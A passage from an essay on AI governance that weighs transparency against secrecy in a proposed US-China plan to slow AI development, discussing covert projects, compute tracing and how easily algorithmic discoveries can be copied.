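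In Gan's model, a follower got most of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and lost access to new ones when the leader paused. Total transparency would keep those ideas available. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and expects that a new method would immediately reach any covert project. It proposes getting most progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a secret project can copy an idea but not a data centre. If the two governments traced nearly all existing chips, as the AI Futures Project expects, a covert team would know as much as its rivals but have far less computing power.

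Some discoveries are also harder to copy than others. A new model design may fit in a short paper, while a huge library of training tasks, or software written for one particular chip, is of little use to a small team. The plan would steer research towards discoveries that are harder to copy. This would work until somebody found a method so efficient that a few thousand chips were enough. Publishing that method would make it available to every hidden project.

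Critics who fear that outcome would rather restrict the research itself. They propose that American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories and that only people with security clearance see the most sensitive results. That would keep new methods from private groups and other countries. It would do much less to stop the two governments from cheating each other, because both would know about an efficient method and either could use it in secret.

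Openness could also make hostile, closely matched rivals more reckless, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But Plan A is meant to let governments slow down together. If one government saw a rival trying something dangerous, the governments could discuss it and ban it for everyone.
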